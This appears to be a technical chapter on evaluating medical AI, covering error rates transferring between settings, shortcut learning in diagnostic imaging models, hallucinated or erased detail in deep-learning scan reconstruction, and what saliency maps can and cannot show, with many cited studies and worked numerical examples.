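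Measurement stability is more plausible when the condition physically produces the signal, as fire does by changing how soil reflects light. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) adds that the two sets of images should come from the same satellite and have similar seasons, soil and land use. A new sensor or software version can break the assumption. If the false-positive rate in the new region were 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from 10% to 7.4%. A different mix of cases can also change the error rates. For example, ECG software that tends to miss mild heart weakness will have a lower sensitivity in a clinic with milder cases.

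Outcome stability is more plausible when the prediction is designed to forecast the outcome, as with a poverty score based on mobile phone records. The same reasoning may apply to a mammogram model that uses dense tissue as a risk factor for later cancer, because the tissue comes before the cancer. But the assumption would fail if anything else, such as a different age range, changed the risk for women with the same score.

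The wrong assumption can also make a successful policy look weak. Suppose a programme pays farmers not to burn their fields, and the share of fields burned falls from 30% to 10%. With stable error rates, the share flagged as burned falls from 31% to 17%. An analyst who converts these shares using the old predictive values gets 30% and 20%, and so reports half the true effect. Rambachan and colleagues prove that this method always shrinks the effect towards zero when the outcome is yes-or-no, the predictions are imperfect and there are no other variables. The proof assumes that the error rates are stable and that the programme affects the images only by changing how many fields are burned. Rambachan and colleagues found the method in half of the papers with remotely sensed outcomes that leading general-interest economics journals published between 2015 and 2024.

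Their alternative divides the change in the signal by the difference in the signal between burned and unburned fields. In the example this is (31 − 17) / (80 − 10), which gives the correct 20 percentage points. When they applied it to a real experiment on crop burning in India, they concluded that the usual method underestimates the programme's effect by 47%. That figure compares two estimates, because nobody had measured burning in the experiment itself at the right time. In a separate study of household poverty in India, where they had measured outcomes, their estimates came close to the results from those measurements.

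Rambachan and colleagues also offer a partial test of their assumptions. Analysts can summarize the same satellite images in different ways, such as by using different wavelengths, and each summary should lead to roughly the same estimated effect. If the estimates differ by more than chance can explain, at least one assumption is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the test could miss a change that affects all the summaries similarly.

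Most existing benchmarks measure how much accuracy drops in a new region, but Dell and Rambachan point out that this does not show which assumption holds. Developers who have confirmed cases from several regions can check whether the error rates or the predictive values vary less between regions. Surveyors who can reach even 100 randomly chosen fields in the new region should find about 10 burned fields if the error rates carried over and about 20 if the predictive values did. If one of the two assumptions is true, choosing the one whose figure is closer to the surveyors' count would be right about nine times in ten.

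## Testing whether the system reads the right signal

A system can score well in a study without detecting the condition. Hospitals, scanners and referral routes leave traces in medical images, and some of them handle far more sick patients than others, so software that recognizes these traces can guess the diagnosis. A shortcut is a feature, like these traces, that predicts the answer in the study data but is not a sign of the condition. People can often tell that a flag makes no sense when they can see the sign themselves, but otherwise they have to find shortcuts by testing.

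### A model that reads only the hospital

Suppose researchers collect chest X-rays of 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats very ill inpatients, 30% of whom have pneumonia, compared with 1% of the patients at hospital B. A model ignores the lungs and gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low score.

The AUC (area under the curve) is calculated by pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who does not. It is the share of pairs in which the patient with pneumonia scores higher, with ties counting half. Here 310 patients have pneumonia and 1,690 do not, which makes 523,900 pairs.

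| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | 1 |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | 0 |
| Same hospital | Same hospital | 210,000 + 9,900 = 219,900 | ½ |

AUC = (297,000 + ½ × 219,900) ÷ 523,900 = 0.78

The model gives every patient at the same hospital the same score, so its AUC within either hospital is 0.5, the same as guessing. With a cut-off between the two scores, its overall sensitivity is still 97%, because it flags all 300 cases at A and misses only the ten at B. Testing it on new patients from the same two hospitals would not expose the problem, because the difference in prevalence would remain.

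### How researchers found the problem

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found nearly this situation in a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The labels showed pneumonia in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each was tested separately.

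On the Indiana images, which were new to it, the network scored 0.815. This was well below 0.931 but no lower than its results within the two training hospitals. The 0.931 was misleading because it included credit for telling the hospitals apart. Some of the difference in prevalence may also have come from the labels, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

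Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the share of X-rays showing pneumonia at the two training hospitals. When it was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

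Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. The model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then paired each test X-ray that showed a fracture with one that did not, matching the two patients more and more closely.

| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
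|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing, so the model had been predicting fractures from the kind of patient and how the hospital had handled them. The model was simple, though, and reduced each X-ray to ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of them, so the model may have had little chance of detecting a fracture line. An Australian model that zoomed in on the hip joint at higher resolution kept an AUC of 0.99 in the same kind of test, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on.

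Software can also detect traits that radiologists believe an image doesn't show. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99. No single feature that they tested explained this result. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model with age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment could still predict race, and in most cases one ninth of the image was nearly as good as the whole.

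*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) reports that neural networks could predict age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but race only poorly. Changing how closely race coincided with age or sex in the training videos could move the AUC for race from 0.53 to 0.85. A network can therefore seem to recognize race when it is recognizing something else that differs between the racial groups in a particular hospital.

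### What work in 2025 and 2026 has added

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, and train only a small final part for their own task. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, show that this does not remove shortcuts. They studied pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. In their training images, 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without a pneumothorax.

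In the first test, a conventional network had an AUC of 0.995 on images where the shortcut works, meaning that patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither. Among patients who had only one of the two, its AUC was 0.226, which is much worse than guessing. This second group includes patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most need the diagnosis.

Kina and Petersen treat this as a calibration problem. Suppose 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax (odds of 3 to 1), compared with 25% of patients without a drain (odds of 1 to 3). The scores of a network calibrated on such data reflect those odds, and dividing them out leaves what the rest of the image contributes. For a patient with a drain and a score of 60%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, or 33%. For a patient without a drain and a score of 40%, the odds rise from 0.67 to 2, or 67%, so this patient now ranks higher.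 With a correction of this kind, fitted to data, the network had an AUC of 0.73 in both groups, so it had retained some information about the lung itself. But the correction requires knowing about the shortcut in advance and recording whether it is present for each patient. The test set also had only 100 images.

Other researchers try to delete the unwanted information. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on tissue slides in which the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The small drop in the disease AUC may mean that the software lost a shortcut, or it may mean that it lost real information, since a hospital's slides can differ because its patients are sicker.

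Shortcuts can also rely on cues that people cannot make out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that software that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans appears to exploit sex and race through such cues. The evidence comes from maps of which parts of the scan influenced the output, so it is less direct than a matched comparison.

### Four breast-risk programs on two makes of machine

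Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, tested four programs that estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram that radiologists have passed as clear. They used 112,621 mammograms taken at two British screening sites between 2014 and 2017, and followed the women for five years, during which 1,225 developed breast cancer. The Cambridge and Huntingdon site used Philips machines, and the Norfolk and Norwich site used GE machines.

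The programs were Mirai, iCAD ProFound AI Risk, Transpara Risk and a Google model. The results appear only under code names because of agreements with the companies. The last column shows the share of future cancers among the women with the highest 4% of scores.

| Program | AUC, Philips | AUC, GE | AUC, both | Future cancers in the top 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 19.7% |
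| DL-2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 19.3% |
| DL-3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 10.4% |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 14.9% |

Only DL-3 differed significantly between the machines. (Rothwell and colleagues also give its GE figure as 0.69.) At each site, about 11 women in 1,000 developed cancer, so recognizing the site could hardly have helped a program. Because each site used only one make of machine, DL-3's difference could come from the machines, the women, or the way staff took the images.

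Three stable programs out of four is encouraging, but not enough for a screening programme that changes its machine supplier. If the machines do cause DL-3's difference, a programme that moved from GE to Philips would lose about a third of DL-3's advantage over guessing. Buyers can't tell which product DL-3 is, because the study uses code names. The study also included no Hologic or Siemens machines, and Rothwell and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to them.

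The old cut-off may stop working even if the AUC is stable. Rothwell and colleagues selected the highest 4% of scores, whatever their values, but a clinic uses a fixed cut-off. If every score rises slightly on the new machine, the clinic flags more women even though the ranking stays the same. Before switching, a programme should run its software on old mammograms from a site that already has the new machine and knows the outcomes. If no such site exists, the programme can at least compare the distribution of scores on the two machines and reset the cut-off, although it will not know for years whether the scores still predict cancer.

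A test should also count the images that the software cannot process. Rothwell and colleagues found that one in eight of the mammograms they collected lacked the standard four views, and none of the programs could process those. DL-1 also failed at first on 1% of the rest, and the researchers had to correct some image files before the programs could read them.

### The tests, in order

Testing should start at hospitals and on equipment that contributed no training data. These hospitals should also differ from the training sites in how patients reach them. A protocol for testing prostate-biopsy software, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, warns that results will be too optimistic if the test data contain the same link between scanner and diagnosis as the training data. A lower score at a new site doesn't prove that the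 system uses a shortcut, because milder cases or different labelling can also lower the score.

The next step is to calculate results separately for each site and device, so that sick patients are compared only with healthy patients from the same place. This immediately reveals the problem with the two-hospital model. The same problem can arise between departments of one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41% of the portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 33% of those from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments apart without error.

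Matched comparisons can control for many suspected variables at once, as in the hip study. The choice of variables matters, because the study's model would have passed if the researchers had matched only on age and sex. Matching also shrinks the test set, which fell from 5,970 X-rays to about 410 in the hip study.

Researchers can then remove or alter a suspected feature, for example by covering a drain or cropping out the left-right marker, and see whether the output changes. This works poorly when the feature is spread throughout the image. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital. Researchers can also add a feature. When the program *RoentMod* added signs of a single disease to normal chest X-rays, existing software often gave higher scores for other diseases as well. This suggests that the software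 uses a shortcut, but an editing program trained on real X-rays may also add traces of diseases that usually occur with the intended one. Engineers have an easier task because they can make a test block with the same welds and markings but no crack.

Another test is whether software can predict something that the signal should not contain. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-Rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' type of health insurance from two sets of X-rays, with AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.68. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) had reported a similar figure and suggested that the network used age as a clue. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues checked whether age, race and sex could explain their own result and found it unlikely. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a network that predicted from knee X-rays,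 with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans.

Such results show that the information is in the image but, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out, not that diagnostic software uses it. A more direct check is to black out the lungs and run the pneumonia software again. If the software still separates sick patients from healthy ones, it must be using something outside the lungs, or perhaps their outline.

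Finally, researchers should report results by patient group, including age, sex, race and whether treatment has begun. Gichoya and colleagues cite chest X-ray software that would wrongly identify Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. Separating treated from untreated patients reveals the drain shortcut.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Most of these tests find only shortcuts that someone has thought of. Researchers can match patients only on variables that the hospital recorded, and can cover only features they know about. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's X-rays came from a different manufacturer's machines, and the hospital's archive stored them with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only by looking through the images after the network had sorted the X-rays by department without error.

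Testing at new sites can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, but only if the shortcut is missing or different there. Hospitals everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a drain and use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so software that relies on either may pass at every site.

The technicians who take and store the images are good people to ask which wrong signals the system might be using. Hospitals should also record the device, its software version, the department, the order priority and the reason for the examination with every image, because researchers may be unable to recover these details later.

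### When an unexplained association is good enough

The new ECG feature that Obermeyer and colleagues linked to sudden cardiac death has no confirmed mechanism, but it may be a real sign of disease rather than a shortcut. An unexplained association like this can justify a second test if it holds across hospitals with different equipment and referral habits, and among patients whom doctors would otherwise consider alike. Somebody also has to keep checking that it holds after the system is deployed.

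A sign that is stable across hospitals is useful only if it is also present before a doctor makes the diagnosis. A chest drain predicts a collapsed lung in every hospital, but it appears only after the diagnosis.

How much the output adds also depends on what its user already knows. Suppose 3% of patients who have a hip X-ray have a fracture, and a recent fall multiplies the odds by four. A patient who has fallen then has a risk of 11%. If the software's flag also multiplies the odds by four, but only because it has detected signs that go with a fall, this patient's risk is still 11%. A doctor who takes the flag as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 33%. In a simulation by Badgeley and colleagues, combining the image score with patient data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account. That loss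 is small, but AUC measures only how well patients are ranked, so it does not measure errors in probability like the doctor's.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous system can use patient and hospital variables freely, whether or not anyone knows it does. Using these variables is reasonable, since age and falls do change the risk, but it is harder to accept that nobody needs to know. Software that relies on which X-rays doctors mark as urgent will become less accurate if the hospital changes its rules for urgent orders, and if nobody knows about that reliance, nobody will know to retest the software.

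Software that relies on an unexplained association needs the strongest evidence when it is used to rule out a condition. If the association is a shortcut, the software will repeatedly miss the same kind of patient, such as one with a collapsed lung but no drain, or a broken hip but no reported fall. Before anyone relies on the software to clear cases, its sensitivity should be measured in a sample of those patients, however rare they are in ordinary data.

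## Checking images that software has reconstructed

A radiologist can look at a brain scan to check whether software was right about a stroke, but software may also have inferred part of the scan. An MRI scanner records radio signals from the tissue in batches over several minutes, and a computer turns them into an image. To save time, some scanners now record only a fraction of the signals, and a neural network trained on complete scans fills in the rest. Other networks remove the grain from CT scans taken with fewer X-rays, or sharpen images that a scanner has already produced. The radiologist then sees a clean picture in which the measured and inferred parts look alike.

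### What the measurements leave open

The standard model of a scan is

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the true picture as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and A describes how the scanner turns x into y. A fast scan takes fewer measurements than there are pixels, so different pictures can produce the same measurements.

Suppose the picture has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The pictures (5, 5), (9, 1) and (1, 9) all fit this measurement. Adding a multiple of (1, −1) turns one into another without changing the sum. The null space of A is the set of all changes to a picture that leave the measurements the same.

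The picture the software shows depends on its training data. If the first pixel was usually the bright one in earlier patients, the software will show something like (9, 1). If half of those patients had (9, 1) and half had (1, 9), the result depends on how the developers trained the network. A network trained to minimize the average squared error will show (5, 5), which no patient had, and erase the bright spot. A network trained to produce realistic pictures will show (9, 1) or (1, 9), and put the bright spot in the wrong place about half the time.

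Developers often check a reconstruction by calculating what the scanner would have measured if the picture were correct and comparing this with the real measurements. All three pictures pass this check perfectly, so passing it cannot rule out an invented or erased detail. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, add that the check becomes less trustworthy as scans get faster, because the null space grows.

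MRI scans can be sped up without guesswork by using several receiver coils, each of which picks up nearby tissue more strongly. Suppose one coil measures the sum of two pixels as 10, and a second coil, which counts the first pixel double, measures 19. Only the values 9 and 1 fit both measurements. Hospitals have long used this method to skip some of the signals a full scan would collect. But the coils can separate only a limited number of pixels, and noise makes the separation less exact.

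In low-dose CT, the scanner may still take every view, but it uses fewer X-rays, so the readings are noisier. A faint tumour can then produce much the same readings as a chance cluster of noise, so software that smooths away the noise may also remove the tumour.

### Early studies

Antun and colleagues reported in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) that learned methods are typically unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the measurements can cause a large error in the picture. The two-pixel example helps explain why. Suppose one patient's pixels are (9, 1) and another's are (1, 9.1), so the measured sums are 10 and 10.1. A network that gets both patients right has to move the bright spot from one pixel to the other when the measurement changes by 1%, and noise alone could cause a change that large.

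*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) defined invented and erased detail mathematically. Its hallucination map compares the reconstruction with the true object in the null space, the part of an object that the scanner's measurements don't capture. Researchers can calculate the map only if they know the true object, so it is useful for testing software but not for checking a new patient's scan.

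In the same year, teams competed in the fastMRI challenge to reconstruct brain scans from partial data. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, note that some entries contained false brain structures. Six radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease, but agreed only moderately. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1, their agreement was 0.46 for scans accelerated fourfold and 0.39 for those accelerated eightfold.

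### How much detail goes missing

Kc and colleagues, who work at the FDA but do not speak for it, wrote a program that compares small patches of a reconstruction with the same patches of a full scan. It flags a patch if the two stop matching at a level of detail the reconstruction should have preserved. When a neural network rebuilt brain MRI scans from a third of the data, the program flagged 43 of 196 patches, or 22%. It flagged 42 when the scans were rebuilt with an older method that uses a fixed mathematical rule instead of training data, so the problem is not unique to neural networks.

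They also tested two networks that restored CT images after a fourfold loss of resolution, and the program flagged 3.7% to 7.5% of patches. In one image, a single loop of bowel had become two. In another, fat looked like air, and air in the wrong place can be a warning sign.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a diagnosis would change. The MRI test used only four images, all of children's brains, though the network had been trained on images of adults. The CT images all came from one patient, and the researchers had used five of them to tune the program. Some of the flagged patches may have been harmless distortions or false alarms.

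In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on detection directly. They scanned each of 44 patients with known liver metastases three times in a row, at three different X-ray doses. They made two versions of each scan, one with a learned method and one with an older noise-reducing method. Two radiologists searched for lesions without knowing the dose or the method. The table shows how many of the 233 lesions of up to 10 mm were found by at least one radiologist.

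| Dose | Noise, older method | Noise, learned method | Lesions found, older method | Lesions found, learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.2 | 7.0 | 185 | 184 |
| 54% of standard | 13.5 | 8.1 | 130 | 128 |
| 36% of standard | 15.4 | 8.8 | 102 | 105 |

The radiologists found 80 fewer small lesions in the learned method's images at the lowest dose than in the older method's images at the standard dose, even though the learned method's images had less noise. A hospital that lowered the dose until the images looked as clean as before would have missed many metastases. At any given dose, though, the learned method did about as well as the older one, so most of the loss came from the lower dose rather than the network. False lesions did not increase, with 25 for the older method at the standard dose and 20 for the learned method at the lowest.

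The true loss may be smaller than the table shows. The third radiologist, who decided which lesions were real, used the standard-dose scans along with all earlier and later imaging, so a lesion visible only at a lower dose was less likely to be counted as real. The low-dose scans were also taken slightly later, when the contrast agent in the liver had begun to fade.

van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, found a similar gap between appearance and diagnosis. Eight radiologists read scans from 120 men, 25 of whom had significant cancer. The AUC was 0.86 with full data, 0.82 with a third of the data and 0.80 with a sixth. The average score for visual quality was 2.74 out of 4 with full data and 2.81 with a sixth.

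They conclude that detection did not fall significantly (p = 0.08). But the 95% interval for the change from using all the data to using a sixth of it runs from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12, so the study cannot rule out a serious loss. When the radiologists also had a second kind of MRI image that was not accelerated, the AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. A clinic could therefore limit the risk by accelerating only some of the images in an examination.

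### Test objects and full scans

A phantom is a physical object of known structure that technicians scan in place of a patient, like the test blocks with planted flaws used in industry. Phantoms usually contain simple shapes, such as discs and wires, in a uniform background. They can show that software blurs edges or shifts brightness, but Kc and colleagues argue that these simple phantoms cannot show whether it will invent anatomy in a patient. Improvements on phantoms may also fail to carry over to patients. Earlier phantom studies had found that the learned method used in the liver study made faint objects easier to detect, but it did not help the radiologists in the liver study find more lesions.

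A full scan of the same patient is a better reference. Researchers can discard part of the raw data from a full scan, have the software reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare the result with the image made from all the data. Both images then show the same body at the same moment. However, the full scan is a reliable reference only if the patient kept still, and a real fast scan may use different settings.

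Researchers can instead scan each patient twice. Mai and colleagues describe a hospital study with 66 pairs of brain examinations, in which one scan took ten minutes and the other took two minutes. Two neuroradiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 pairs. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that might have been a stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used slices 5 mm thick instead of 4 mm, so the software may not have caused the difference.

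How researchers compare the two pictures matters as much as how they obtain them. A common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is based on the squared error averaged over the whole image. Mai and colleagues calculate how far it falls when software erases a lesion. If the lesion takes up a share f of the brain, and the squared error inside it is r times the error elsewhere, then

fall in PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 + f × (r − 1)) decibels

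A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres in a 1.4-litre brain has f = 0.00007. If r is 100, the PSNR falls by 0.03 decibels. Reducing the error in the rest of the brain by just 1% would more than offset that, so software that erases the stroke can still score higher. In the CT tests by Kc and colleagues, the network with the higher PSNR also had more flagged patches.

Developers therefore need to measure the error inside lesions separately, which requires scans that contain lesions. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found that those using public data relied on eleven datasets, none designed for acute stroke or bleeding. Stroke collections exist, but they lack the raw measurements, so nobody can use the usual public data to test whether a fast scan still shows an acute stroke.

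### Asking radiologists for a diagnosis

Many reader studies ask radiologists how good the images look. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a network rebuilt scans from half the data. One neuroradiologist, who read the scans of 80 patients, gave the rebuilt images higher scores than the full scans on several measures, including overall quality. A second, who read the scans of 21 of those patients, found no significant difference, except that the full scans had less noise. The rebuilt images can't contain more information about the patient than the full scans, so the higher scores probably reflect a smoother appearance. The scores don't measure whether either reader would have missed a stroke.

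A study that judges reconstruction software by the diagnoses readers make from its images has to count both missed and false findings. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* counted both for three readers. Their false findings fell from 95 to 72, from 166 to 133 and from 71 to 39 with the newer of two learned reconstruction methods. But the study did not compare either method with a conventional scan, so a metastasis that both methods erased may have gone unnoticed.

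Where possible, a biopsy or later scans should establish whether a patient has the disease. In the prostate study, 71 of the 95 men without significant cancer counted as healthy because a radiologist had judged their full scan clear. A tumour visible only on the fast scan would have counted as a false alarm.

Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. If the limit were 0.05, the prostate study would not have shown that sixfold acceleration is safe, because its interval includes a loss of 0.12.

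### What one maker submitted

SubtleHD-CT is a program that reduces noise in finished CT images. Subtle Medical applied to the FDA for clearance in December 2025 and received it in May 2026 because the FDA found the program substantially equivalent to an earlier product (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *SubtleHD-CT (1.x) (K254120)* (2026) republishes the summary of the company's evidence, which describes a reader study and tests on phantoms.

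All the quantitative image tests used phantoms, one of them digital. The program reduced noise and made simulated round lesions easier to detect, according to a calculated index. Work by Kc and colleagues suggests that such tests provide little information about whether the program invents or erases anatomy.

In the reader study, radiologists compared the original and enhanced images side by side for 270 patient cases. The cases covered many body parts and five makes of scanner, and came from sources that had contributed no training data. The enhanced images met the standard for usefulness because their average score was at least 3 out of 5, meaning the same as the original or better. The summary does not report how many lesions the radiologists found or missed.

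The company also had to show that the program adds no artefact that could affect a diagnosis "in any image". It reports an average score of 2 or better on a three-point scale. But an average of 2 doesn't show that every image scored at least 2, since half could have scored 1 and the other half 3. The number of images that scored below 2 would have been more informative.

The clearance covers CT images from any make of scanner. But the summary warns that the program's performance may be unknown on images made with iterative or learned reconstruction, although the reader study included some. Before buying such a program, a hospital should find out which reconstruction method its scanners use.

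The main safeguard is that radiologists are supposed to use the enhanced image alongside the original, which stays available. This helps if they look at both. They can't make this comparison with a fast MRI scan, because the scanner never recorded the missing data.

### Uncertainty maps

Some software produces many pictures that fit the measurements and maps how much they differ at each pixel. In the example where half the earlier patients had (9, 1) and half had (1, 9), the map would show a range of 1 to 9 for both pixels, so a doctor would know that the position of the bright spot is a guess.

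To test such a map, researchers check its coverage, the share of true values that fall within the stated ranges. Ranges described as 95% should contain about 95% of the pixel values in full scans. But good overall coverage can hide errors in rare cases. Suppose that, among 100 earlier patients whose pixels summed to 10, 99 had (5, 5) and one had a lesion, (9, 1). Software that has learned these frequencies perfectly can state a 95% range for each pixel that contains only the value 5. That range will be right for 99% of such patients but wrong for every patient with the lesion.

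Mai and colleagues make the same point about real scans, that a network that removes a lesion will also assign low uncertainty to the place where the lesion was. Evaluators therefore have to measure coverage inside known lesions, separately for small and large ones. Until they do, a doctor should not take low uncertainty as evidence that no lesion is there.

### Keeping the raw data

An engineer who has the raw data and a description of how the scanner took them can separate the measured part of a picture from the part that the software supplied. In the two-pixel example, (9, 1) splits into (5, 5), which comes from the measured sum, and (4, −4), which the software added. The split shows which details depend on the software, but not whether the software was right. A hospital can also use the raw data to rebuild an old scan with another method if someone later questions the first.

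Mai and colleagues report that commercial scanners usually export only the finished images, not the raw data, after processing that the makers do not disclose. Outsiders cannot carry out this analysis on a scanner in use without the raw data. A hospital has the best chance of getting access to the data if it asks before buying the scanner.

If treatment depends on a detail that the software may have invented, the surest check is to take more measurements by repeating that part of the scan without acceleration. But if the software erases a lesion, nobody has a reason to repeat the scan. A hospital could find out how often lesions are erased by giving a random sample of patients both a full scan and a fast one, and having different radiologists read the two. If 29 lesions of a given kind show up on the full scans and the readers find every one on the fast scans, the fast scans pass the same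 29-of-29 test that NASA accepts for metal inspections.

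## What an explanation of the output can establish

A doctor who cannot check a flag may still ask for an explanation of it. An explanation may state any of three things: where in the signal the output came from, which feature there produced it, and why that feature indicates the condition. Most explanation software gives only the location. In the ECG model of sudden cardiac death that Obermeyer and colleagues built, one location is the end of the main spike of the heartbeat, in one of the twelve views of the heart that an ECG records. The feature there is a slurred rather than sharp fall in voltage, and the reason may be scar tissue that breaks up the electrical wave passing through the heart.

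### How heat maps work

A heat map colours the parts of an image according to how much they affect the output. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* traces the approach back to a simple calculation, the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. This is how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Suppose a model scores a two-pixel picture as

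score = 2 × x₁ + 0.1 × x₂

and the pixels have the values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 30. The derivatives are 2 and 0.1, so the map highlights the first pixel. Another common method multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which gives 2 and 3, so its map highlights the second pixel. Both maps are correct. One shows which pixel the score is most sensitive to, and the other shows how much each pixel adds to the score of 5 compared with a black picture. A doctor who sees only the colours cannot tell which of these the map shows.

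Grad-CAM, a popular method, takes its derivatives at a late stage of the network, where the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid. It works without retraining or changing the network, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* notes, but the map is blurry. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the X-ray covers 35 centimetres, each cell is 5 centimetres wide, larger than many tumours. Occlusion, a slower and more direct method, covers one part of the picture at a time and records how far the score falls.

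### Early tests of the maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and redrawing the map. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned. In the two-pixel example, random weights of 0.4 and −1.3 would change the map completely. But the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some methods, including guided backpropagation, are insensitive to the weights. Their maps can trace the ribs and heart sharply and look convincing, whatever the network has learned.

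*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the images in the test. The researchers built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on them. They could judge the maps because they knew which object mattered. For an ordinary X-ray, nobody knows what the correct map would look like. Passing the test therefore shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that the map represents it accurately.

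*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares maps from seven methods with outlines that experts had drawn around the disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

A map that looks focused can also be a poor guide to what the network needs. In 2024, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reported a test that keeps only the part of a chest X-ray that a map ranks highest and measures how well the network's prediction is preserved. Grad-CAM and a related method scored 0.594 and 0.491, lower than the 0.683 from choosing that part at random, although their maps looked more focused than those of the best method, which scored 0.735.

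### Agreement with the expert or with the software

Researchers commonly use two measures to compare a map with an expert's outline. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counts a hit if the map's highest point falls inside the outline. It also calculates the overlap, which is the area the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover together. If the outline covers 100 pixels, the map covers 300, and they share 80, the overlap is 80/320, or 25%.

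*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that such measures test whether the map agrees with the expert's outline, not whether the output depends on the outlined area. In the well-known set of brain tumour scans it uses, software can predict the type of tumour from information outside the tumour, so a map that closely matches the tumour could hide what the software relies on.

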